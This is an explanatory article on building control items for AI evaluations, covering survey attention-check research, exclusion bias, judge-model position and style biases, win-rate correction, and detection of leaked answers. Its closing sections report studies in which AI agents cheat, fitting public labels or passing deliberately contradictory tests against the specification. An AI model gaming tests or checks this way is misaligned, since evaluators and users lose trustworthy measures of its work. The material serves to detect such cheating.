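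Models can also pass in both ways. A model that picks a number at random between 0 and 1 has about a 6% chance of landing within 0.03 of the correct answer to most items, so it will rarely pass several controls. A model that always answers 0.5 will pass every control if they are all fair coin flips.

People can also read a check carefully and still give worthless answers to the other questions. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* covers 62,639 people who took the same survey. Pew classed people as bogus if they reported living outside the country, gave several answers unrelated to the questions, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. The attention check was an instruction to choose "Silver", which 84% of the bogus respondents followed. Three-quarters of them passed both this check and a check for answering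 too quickly. In the sample from a crowdsourcing website, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else. Pew's explanation is that some were trying hard to give answers the pollster would accept.

The result of one check also only weakly predicts the result of the next. When Lundmark, Silber and colleagues gave people a second check later in the Swedish survey, 86% of those who had passed the first check passed the second, but so did 74% of those who had failed the first. An evaluator should not judge a model by a single control.

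### Can a trap change the later answers?

A trick question may make people suspicious of the questions that follow. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz tested this in two online experiments. Half the participants answered a trick question before a reasoning task, and half answered it afterward. Those who answered it first did better on math problems with tempting wrong answers and on a test of reasoning about probabilities.

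The effect does not seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) found that familiar distortions, such as a tendency to choose whichever option comes first, were just as strong after a trap question as before one. In *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021) also found that seeing an instructed-response item did not change how people answered the rest of the survey.

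Evaluations of probability judgment resemble the reasoning tasks more than the opinion questions. If controls share a prompt with substantive items, the evaluator should write them as plain questions, without tricks or remarks about paying attention. Otherwise the model may reason more carefully in the evaluation than in ordinary use.

### What happens when researchers exclude people who fail

Oppenheimer and colleagues had a good reason to propose excluding people who failed the attention check. They asked 213 people how much they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. Half read that it came from a fancy resort and half that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people will pay more at a resort, but the full sample showed no such difference. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort soda and $2.05 for the store soda. Those who failed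 offered $2.43 for the resort soda and $3.05 for the store soda, but their answers varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

A much larger test found little benefit from excluding people who fail attention checks. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues analyzed 66 data collections with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom had failed a check. Excluding them raised the average effect of the experimental treatments from 0.05 to 0.06. Either way, 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant, though two gained significance and two lost it. The people who failed were evidently still paying some attention, because 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction among them alone. Discarding 40% of a sample also widens the margin of error by about 29% if the remaining answers are as spread out as before.

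Excluding people who failed strengthened the effects most in studies that used a manipulation check, which asks people what the experiment told them. The stronger effects are not necessarily more accurate, because all these checks came after the treatment, which could have influenced who passed.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that excluding people in this situation can create an effect where none exists, even if the same share of people fail in every condition. Their proof uses three equal groups of people, and the same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good prompts on 300 batches of questions, each with its own controls:

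| Batches | Brier score with either prompt | Controls with prompt A | Controls with prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 0.30 | Fail | Pass |
| 100 easy | 0.10 | Pass | Fail |
| 100 easy | 0.10 | Pass | Pass |

Each prompt fails on 100 batches. After the evaluator excludes them, prompt A has only easy batches left and scores 0.10. Prompt B keeps 100 hard batches and 100 easy ones, so it scores 0.20. Prompt A now looks twice as good, although the prompts performed identically on every batch.

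Real experiments show the same danger. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a study of public support for using nuclear weapons, 6.4% of people failed the check in one condition and 7.5% in another. But women made up 25% of those who failed in the first condition and 64% in the second, so excluding everyone who failed would have left the two conditions with different mixes of people. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, and then had to say which it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Excluding those who failed therefore mixed participants' existing beliefs with the effect of the story, and made a hypothesis that was probably false appear to be confirmed.

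Aronow and colleagues recommend checking attention before the treatment, so that the treatment cannot affect the result of the check. An evaluator can likewise test the response format and parser before comparing any prompts. A model can also answer the same batch with both prompts without remembering the first attempt, which survey respondents usually cannot do. The evaluator can then compare the prompts on only the batches that pass with both. In the example, those are the last 100 easy batches, on which both prompts correctly score 0.10. This comparison is fair, but it leaves out all the hard questions.

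### Giving people another try

In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made people repeat it until they passed. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second try. Those who failed at first then offered an average of $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. The researchers recommend this approach where possible because it improves the answers without losing any participants.

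The questions may also need revising. Rettig and Blom (2024), who studied whether people read survey texts of different lengths, warn that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the remaining sample. They recommend shortening the questions so that people of different backgrounds and abilities will read them properly.

A person who has to repeat a failed attention check may read the rest of the survey more carefully, but a model that gets each item in a fresh context carries nothing over from a second attempt. Even if it passes the control on that attempt, its answers to the other items are as unreliable as before. The evaluator has to change something that every item shares, such as the instructions or the response format, and then rerun the items.

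### Choosing a tolerance

The evaluator should set a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as a pass on a known-probability item, and write it down before the first run. An answer that is off by 0.04 fails with a tolerance of 0.03 but passes with 0.05, so someone who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can choose which models fail.

The tolerance should be wide enough to allow harmless rounding but narrow enough to expose the faults the evaluator wants to catch. A tolerance of 0.03 allows a model to round 1/6 to 0.17 or 0.15. But if an item's correct answer is 0.49, the same tolerance would also pass a model that always answers 0.5, or one that gives the probability of the opposite event, 0.51. An item with a correct answer of 0.2 would catch both faults.

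A tolerance of 0.03 is too loose for rare events. If the correct probability is 0.02, an answer of 0.05 passes even though it is 2.5 times the correct value, and so does an answer of 0. For correct probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, the evaluator could instead require the answer's odds to be within a factor of two of the correct odds. Answers from roughly 0.01 to 0.04 would then pass in this example. Items with a correct answer of exactly 0 or 1 still need an absolute tolerance, because their odds are zero or infinite and no other answer is within a fixed factor of them.

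A tolerance makes sense for a die roll, or for a simulated case whose rule is in the prompt. But if the model has to learn the rule from examples, the evaluator should report the size of the error instead of a pass or a failure.

### Choosing how many misses to allow

A capable model with a working prompt and parser will still make an occasional slip. Suppose a trial on many different controls suggests that a sound set-up misses 2% of them, and that each run of the evaluation contains 20 independent controls. The evaluator can use the binomial distribution to calculate how often a run will pass:

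| Misses allowed | Sound set-up (misses 2%) | Rare fault (misses 5%) | Common fault (misses 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 35.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 73.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 92.5% | 9.1% |

Requiring a perfect score would fail a third of sound runs. Allowing one miss would fail only 6% of them and still catch nearly all runs with the common fault. That is a reasonable rule here, but an evaluator who tests eight models once each would still have a 39% chance of failing at least one sound run. The evaluator should therefore read the replies from a failed run before deciding whether to exclude it.

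No rule in the table deals well with the rare fault. The evaluator can detect it by adding up the misses across all runs, as long as different runs use different controls. In 100 runs with 2,000 controls in total, a sound set-up would miss about 40 controls and one with the rare fault would miss about 100.

Counting misses also treats an error of 0.04 the same as an error of 0.8. The rule can also flag for reading any reply with an error above, say, 0.3, even if the run passes overall. A single answer of 0.9 where 0.1 is correct may mean the model has reversed the question, and it may have done the same on substantive items.

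### Telling a broken set-up from a weak model

When a run fails, the evaluator can fix the set-up and rerun the evaluation, keep the run with a flag, or exclude it. The right choice depends on why the run failed. The evaluator may not be able to tell this from the recorded number alone, so they should read the model's full reply.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
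| The model wrote "1 in 6" and the parser recorded 1 | Parser | Fix the parser and apply it again to all saved replies |
| The reply stops before the answer | Length limit | Raise the limit and rerun the affected items |
| The model gave its confidence in its verdict, and the prompt allowed that reading | Prompt | Clarify the prompt and rerun all items for all models |
| The prompt was clear and the model made a mistake in Bayes' rule | Model | Keep the run and report the error |
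| The cause is still unclear | Unknown | Keep the run, flag it, and give the score with and without it |

A rerun is justified when the set-up is broken, because the recorded answers don't show what the model can do. Failures caused by a weakness of the model belong in the result, since the evaluation is meant to find them. A repair may therefore clarify what the model should report, but it should not help with the calculation. For example, a repair could add "Give the probability of default, even if you think default is unlikely", but not "Remember to use Bayes' rule", because a model that needs that reminder on the controls will probably also need it on the substantive items.

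Sometimes the set-up is part of what the evaluator is testing. If a bank already uses a prompt and parser to assess loans, and the parser misreads one reply in 20, those errors are affecting real decisions. The bank should fix the parser, but a report on how the system has been working should include the errors.

The evaluator should also avoid rerunning failed runs until they pass. If a model fails 30% of its runs at random, allowing up to three attempts at each run raises the pass rate to 97.3% without improving the model. The evaluator should rerun only after a specific repair, and should report how many runs failed before it.

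### What the filtered score hides

Suppose a model completes 100 runs and fails the controls in 20 of them because of its own mistakes. Its Brier score on the substantive items is 0.15 in the runs that pass and 0.30 in the runs that fail. Across all the runs, the score is

(80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.18.

If the evaluator excludes the failed runs, the published loss is 0.15. Users get the failed runs too, so their loss will be 0.18, or 20% higher. The difference equals the share of runs that fail multiplied by how much worse they score than passing runs, here 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

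Such a difference can reverse a ranking. A second model that never fails the controls and scores 0.16 looks worse than the first model, whose filtered score is 0.15. But people who use every answer would be better off with the second model, because the first model scores 0.18 when all its answers are counted.

The filtered score is the right one for users who will run the same controls and discard any run that fails. These users get a score of 0.15, but only on 80% of runs, and they need another way to handle the rest. If they pass the other 20% to human experts, the comparison should also include the cost of the experts.

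The failed runs can also show whether the controls are useful. The survey company SurveyEngine's guide *The science of attention checks* recommends separately analyzing the full sample, the people who passed every check, and those who failed at least one. In the example, the failed runs score twice as badly on the substantive items, so the controls seem to detect a problem that also affects the real questions. If both groups had scored 0.18, excluding the failures would have removed a fifth of the data without changing the score.

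If a broken set-up caused all 20 failures, their score of 0.30 does not measure the model's judgment and should not count. The evaluator should still rerun the same questions instead of dropping them. A length limit, for example, is most likely to cut off replies to long and difficult questions, so the other 80 runs would contain the easier ones. If the repaired runs score 0.20, the overall score is 0.16, and publishing the 0.15 from the other 80 runs would make the model look better than it is.

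## Testing a judge model with pairs that do not differ

The simplest control for a judge model that compares answers is a pair of identical answers. If the judge can declare a tie, it should. If it must choose, it should pick the first answer about as often as the second over many such pairs.

When a judge compares two equally good but differently worded answers in both orders, the evaluator should record which position won as well as which answer. A judge that always picks the answer shown first will pick each answer once, which looks like a fair split. If the answers are identical, swapping them doesn't change the prompt, so only the position is worth recording.

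### The Judge Datasheet

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tests, which they call the Judge Datasheet. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They tested three open-weight judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and allowed them to declare ties.

In the first test, the two answers in each pair were both empty, both only blank space, or identical. Each judge made 120 of these comparisons.

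The second test used 60 pairs of answers, and the two answers in each pair were equal in quality. Each of ten tasks had a checklist of five required points, and the two answers in a pair covered the same points in different words. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. A judge that chose the same answer both times was responding to the wording, and one that chose the same position both times was responding to the order.

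The third test used pairs of answers that differed in quality by known amounts. The better answer contained every required point in the worse one, plus between one and five more. Answers to the same task were about the same length, so a judge could not succeed just by choosing the longer one. The judges again saw each pair in both orders, which gave 100 comparisons with a one-point difference and 20 with a five-point difference.

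| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference between empty or identical answers | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Stated a preference between reworded answers | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
| Reworded pairs: same answer preferred in both orders | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Reworded pairs: same position preferred in both orders | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Reworded pairs: preference in one order, tie in the other | 0 | 1 | 21 |
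| Reworded pairs: tie in both orders | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Chose the better answer, one-point difference | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Chose the better answer, five-point difference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages for reworded answers are shares of all comparisons, so a pair counts as half if the judge states a preference in only one order. For Qwen2.5-32B, that gives (5 + 21/2)/60 = 25.8%.

Llama-3.1-8B failed the first test badly, with a result of 66.7% (95% interval 57.8% to 74.5%). Almost all its preferences between reworded answers followed position. Its 61% accuracy on the one-point pairs was poor, since it never declared a tie on them and guessing would have been right half the time. It needed a difference of four points to reach 75%.

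Qwen2.5-14B made no errors on the first test and detected every missing point, but it almost never rated two reworded answers as equally good. An evaluator who used only empty and identical pairs would have missed this fault. Qwen2.5-32B had the best results overall, but it still chose one answer over the other in about a quarter of the reworded comparisons.

These results come from three open-weight models and artificial checklists, with no human verdicts for comparison. The intervals for the reworded pairs are probably too narrow, because those pairs came from only ten tasks. A consistent preference for one wording is a fault only if the evaluator doesn't want style to count.

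### What a stricter tie instruction costs

Usami and colleagues then told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style, length or other surface features. Its false preferences between reworded answers fell from 25.8% to 0%. But it chose the better answer in only 50% of the one-point comparisons, down from 94%.

The judge declared a tie on every pair whose difference it no longer detected. It never chose the worse answer under either instruction, and it still detected every five-point difference. The new instruction raised the judge's threshold for stating a preference but did not make it better at telling answers apart. Usami and colleagues did not retest the empty and identical pairs with the stricter instruction.

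A judge that declares every pair a tie gets a perfect score on null pairs, so an evaluator also needs pairs with a real difference. That difference should be small, because the five-point pairs in this experiment would have shown no downside.

Larger commercial models show the same trade-off. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on answers with and without citation-style formatting. In one set of pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this kind of preference.

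Zhao and colleagues also prepared 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one had citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2% of the time, and the other two judges chose it 11% to 15% of the time. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Even the next strictest instruction reduced Claude's rate to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79.0%.

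The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was simply wrong, so a test using pairs with an obvious error would have missed the problem. An evaluator should instead use pairs with the smallest difference that matters in the substantive comparisons, for example by removing one required point from a good answer.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost detections by splitting the task into two calls. The first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, and the second compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at more than five times the cost. However, the first call does part of the judging because it notes what is missing.

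### Identical pairs are an easy test of position bias

Judges can show little bias between identical answers and still have strong biases on other pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers. The share of verdicts for the first answer and the share for the second never differed by more than 0.04. But when the same content appeared once with headings and lists and once as plain prose, the preference for the formatted version ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

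Soumik's score for identical pairs can also hide a fault. A judge that never declares a tie but picks each position half the time scores 0, the same as a judge that always declares a tie. The evaluator should also report the share of identical pairs for which the judge picks a winner.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the judges with almost no position bias on Soumik's identical pairs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of real answers, each shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of choosing the first answer was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Across the 21 judges, the distance from an even split ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B.

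Position matters most when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the judges had to choose, they picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

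The favored position was usually the one next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Null pairs therefore need the same layout as the substantive pairs.

Random variation can also change a verdict when the order of the answers changes. If a judge ignores position and independently picks the better answer with probability c each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in 55.4% of pairs across a panel of four open-weight model families, more than this kind of random variation can explain.

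Allowing ties does not reliably solve the problem. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. Judges often declared a tie in one order and a preference in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but in the layout that put the article first, its share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts still rose from 53% to 70%.

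In a separate version of the task, the judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as fluency. Having the judges first analyze the summaries in writing and also letting them answer "Equal" cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But in both orders, the judges then declared ties for more than half of the comparisons and named the same winner for only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts, so they could not tell how many of these ties were correct.

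### Repeating the same comparison

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of similarly good answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% for one.

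Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the ordinary setting, a single verdict matched the majority of the 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed about three trials to match the 50-trial majority 90% of the time, and 11 trials to match it 95% of the time. These figures come from only 29 tasks and two models from one company, and the answers were deliberately close in quality.

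A verdict can match the majority of 50 trials and still be wrong, because repetition averages out random variation but preserves any bias. Among Norman and colleagues' judges, Qwen 3 8B had both the strongest position bias and the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of 29 tasks and interprets this as a bias toward the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers and GPT-4o all the B answers. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may therefore have preferred its own writing, an explanation that a test with identical answers would rule out.

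### Agreement corrected for chance

Evaluators often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people. Agreement can be high by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 test pairs have no real difference, a judge that always declares a tie will match the correct verdict on 80% of the pairs without reading any of them.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

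κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement the judge would reach if it gave each verdict as often as it does now, but without regard to the pair. For the judge that always declares a tie, chance agreement is also 80%, so κ is 0.

On MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85.1% of the time but had a κ of 0.484. For all 21 judges, the two measures differed by roughly 34 to 41 points. Although Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, chance cannot explain all of it. If chance agreement were about one-third, as they suggest, 85.1% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them. Much of the gap may therefore arise because judges fail to recognize ties, which null pairs can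 test directly.

Kappa can also fail if the evaluator always puts the better answer first. A judge that is right 95% of the time then picks the first answer 95% of the time, so chance agreement is also 95% and κ is 0. Raw agreement can instead be too high, because a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%. Norman and colleagues encountered this problem with RewardBench, a set of chosen and rejected answers whose standard loading program puts every chosen answer first. After they randomized the order, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

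Even a good κ combines different errors into one number, so an evaluator should also report false preferences on null pairs and missed differences on the other pairs.

### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the win rate it produces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a standard formula from medical testing. Leave ties aside and suppose that model A's answer is truly better on a share θ of questions. The judge picks A with probability q₁ when A is better, and picks B with probability q₀ when B is better. A's observed win rate, p, includes both correct and mistaken wins:

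p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose that q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If A is better on half of the questions, the judge reports a win rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50, which is the true rate. Lee and colleagues extend the method to comparisons with ties by using a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each correct verdict.

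An evaluator cannot estimate q₁ and q₀ from null pairs alone, because neither answer in a null pair is better. Pairs from a quality ladder do give estimates, but these depend on the size of the quality difference. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 61% of pairs that differed by one point and 100% of pairs that differed by five. The evaluator therefore usually needs human verdicts on a sample of the substantive comparisons.

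### When the correction fails

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. A win rate based on 250 comparisons is typically off by about 3 percentage points by chance. The correction increases this error to 5 points if J is 0.6 and to 30 points if J is 0.1. Errors in the estimates of q₀ and q₁ add further uncertainty.

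The correction can also fail if the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose a judge marks individual answers right or wrong, and two models are each right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, but accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's. Their raw scores are 66% and 74%. If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's error rates, the scores become 60% and 73%, which widens a false gap from 8 points to 13.

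*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
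| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong conclusion much stronger. Using separate rates avoided a confident mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the share of a model's answers that are correct in a labeled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. It gives the judge's scores less weight when the judge is poor. Here it identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead.

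A judge's error rates are likely to differ when it compares its own family of models with others. Awuni and colleagues found that all four families in their study favored their own members, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with the difference and its interval. If J is low or differs greatly between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favorable result.

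*LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an alternative that estimates the judge's biases and the models' scores in one statistical model, so the final result includes the uncertainty about the judge.

Human labels may be better used to compute scores directly than to correct a weak judge. Lee and colleagues compared corrected judge scores with scores from human verdicts alone, using the same number of human labels for both. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected scores more precise than the human-only scores.

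## Using chance ceilings to detect leaked answers and cheating

The chance ceiling also helps detect cheating. It is 50% for fair coin tosses, so a model that calls 95 out of 100 correctly must have had information from outside the question. It may have found the answer key, or the evaluator may have accidentally left the results in the prompt. Both are forms of leakage, which is access to answers or outcomes that the model should not have.

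An evaluator measuring judgment ignores how the coin landed, but a leak reveals that result. To detect leaks, the evaluator therefore has to toss the coin, record each result and count the correct calls.

### How many correct calls are too many?

Someone who guesses at 20 fair coin tosses gets 15 or more right with probability

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.021,

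where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 20. For a single model, 15 correct calls are fairly strong evidence of a leak. But an evaluator who screens 50 honest models this way will flag about one of them on average, and has a 65% chance of flagging at least one.

A stricter threshold prevents most false alarms, but with only 20 tosses it also misses most partial leaks. Using more tosses solves both problems:

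| Tosses | Correct calls that trigger a flag | Expected false alarms among 50 honest models | Chance of flagging a model that has seen half the answers and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 1.03 | 62% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 100 | 66 | 0.04 | 99.7% |

Small leaks are much harder to find. If a model has seen only one answer in ten, the evaluator needs about 1,500 tosses to have an 80% chance of catching it while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 models that have seen none.

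Lowering the chance ceiling exposes leaks with fewer items than adding coin tosses does. Suppose a computer picks one of 1,000 equally likely codes for each of 20 items, and the model has to name it. A model that hasn't seen any of the codes gets two or more right with probability 0.0002, while a model that has seen two of them always does. Guessing some numbers more often than others doesn't improve a model's chances, because the computer picks each code independently of the guess.

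Each model should get different tosses. Many models favor heads, so if 15 of 20 shared tosses happened to land heads, the evaluator would flag every model that always answers "heads". The answer key must also be random, so it should come from a random number generator, not a language model.

If the model states probabilities instead of making calls, the evaluator can divide the probability it gave to what happened by the true probability of that outcome. For a model with no leaked information, this ratio averages

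p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

In an honest run, the product of the ratios over independent items also averages 1, so its chance of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct side of each of 12 fair coins, the product is 1.8¹² = 1,157. This version also works when the items have different probabilities.

### When an agent can try repeatedly

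All these figures assume a single attempt. If an agent makes 100 sets of random guesses about 20 tosses, checks the score each time and keeps the best set, it has an 88% chance of getting at least 15 right. Its score is then inflated even though it has not read the answers.

The remedy is to score the final submission on new coin flips. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents a prediction task in which every label was a coin flip and the data contained only random noise. The agents could check their accuracy on a public test set as often as they liked. It then measured their accuracy on a hidden set with fresh labels, so any gain from fitting the public labels would not carry over.

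Two AI judges classed 11.7% and 21.0% of the runs on this task as cheating, an average of 16.3%. They disagreed more on this task than on the others. In the runs classed as cheating, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.5 points in the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts.

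The same agents cheated much more, at rates of 82.5% and 72.5%, on two tasks that contained a real pattern as well as a shortcut. A low cheating rate on pure coin flips therefore does not show that an agent will behave well on more realistic tasks.

### Perfect scores from agents with the answers

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has the answers to their simulated cases. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote programs to classify 500 memos. In half of the trials, it had those same memos with their outcomes and an instruction to maximize accuracy on that exact set. Many of the resulting programs scored 100%.

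These three programs come from the easiest versions of two worlds:

| World | Model had the test answers | Observed accuracy | Accuracy against the true probabilities | Chance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Yes | 100% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Covert transfer | Yes | 100% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Covert transfer | No | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

Luck cannot plausibly explain the perfect scores. An honest program would classify all 500 credit memos correctly with a probability of at most 0.975⁵⁰⁰, or about three in a million. Ranking the programs by observed accuracy also puts the third program last, although it makes the best possible decision on every memo.

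Removing the answers and rerunning a program is a less reliable check. When Dai and colleagues did this, the credit program's accuracy fell to 83.8%, but the second program's predictions did not change, even though the model had used the answers to write it.

The credit program's drop also shows a weakness of the ceiling test. A program that is right 83.8% of the time without leaked answers could use a few of them to reach 95% and still be below the 97.5% ceiling. The evaluator can catch this by comparing the program's number of correct verdicts with the number expected from its own choices.

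Suppose the more likely outcome has probability 0.9 on each of 200 items. A model picks it on 175 items and the less likely outcome on the other 25. The model should get about 175 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.1 = 160 right, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If it gets 180 right, its score of 90% only equals the ceiling, but is 4.7 standard deviations above the score expected from its choices.

Dai and colleagues show that true probabilities can expose a leak. Because they gave the agents permission to use the answers, their results don't show how often models would exploit a leak without permission.

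### Coding tests with a ceiling below 100%

A correct program normally passes every test, so coding evaluations have no chance ceiling unless the evaluator creates one, for example by accepting only one of several valid answers, chosen at random. If a question asks for any prime number below 10 and the answer key contains only one of 2, 3, 5 and 7, a model that gives a valid answer will match the key 25% of the time.

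Lodkaew, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to programs in *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* Their method, CapCode, randomizes the tests so that the best honest score is below 100%, and they treat a score well above this cap as evidence of cheating. They report that CapCode detected cheating on several datasets while preserving the ranking of models. They also report that their training reward, CapReward, which discourages scores above the cap, reduced cheating.

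The cap applies to the average score, since an honest program will pass some randomized tests by luck. The cap also makes scores noisier. With a cap of 50%, a perfect programmer would usually pass between 40 and 60 of 100 tasks, so the evaluator needs more tasks to tell two good models apart.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) lowered the ceiling to zero by changing the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification and report any faulty tests. In one version, they changed a single expected result, such as by requiring a function to return 5 where the specification calls for 4. In the other, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it. Any pass shows that the model violated the specification.

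GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 54.0% of the contradictory tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. It passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, but only 2.9% of similarly changed tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter problems.

These rates depend on the instructions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%. Some passes may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether the tests or the specification takes priority. An evaluator should publish the prompt with the result.

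A ceiling of zero removes the need to allow for luck, but only if the tasks are impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the changed SWE-bench tests on the known correct solution and on the unmodified code. They removed any task that either one passed, since honest passes on those tasks would have counted as cheating. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed result and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

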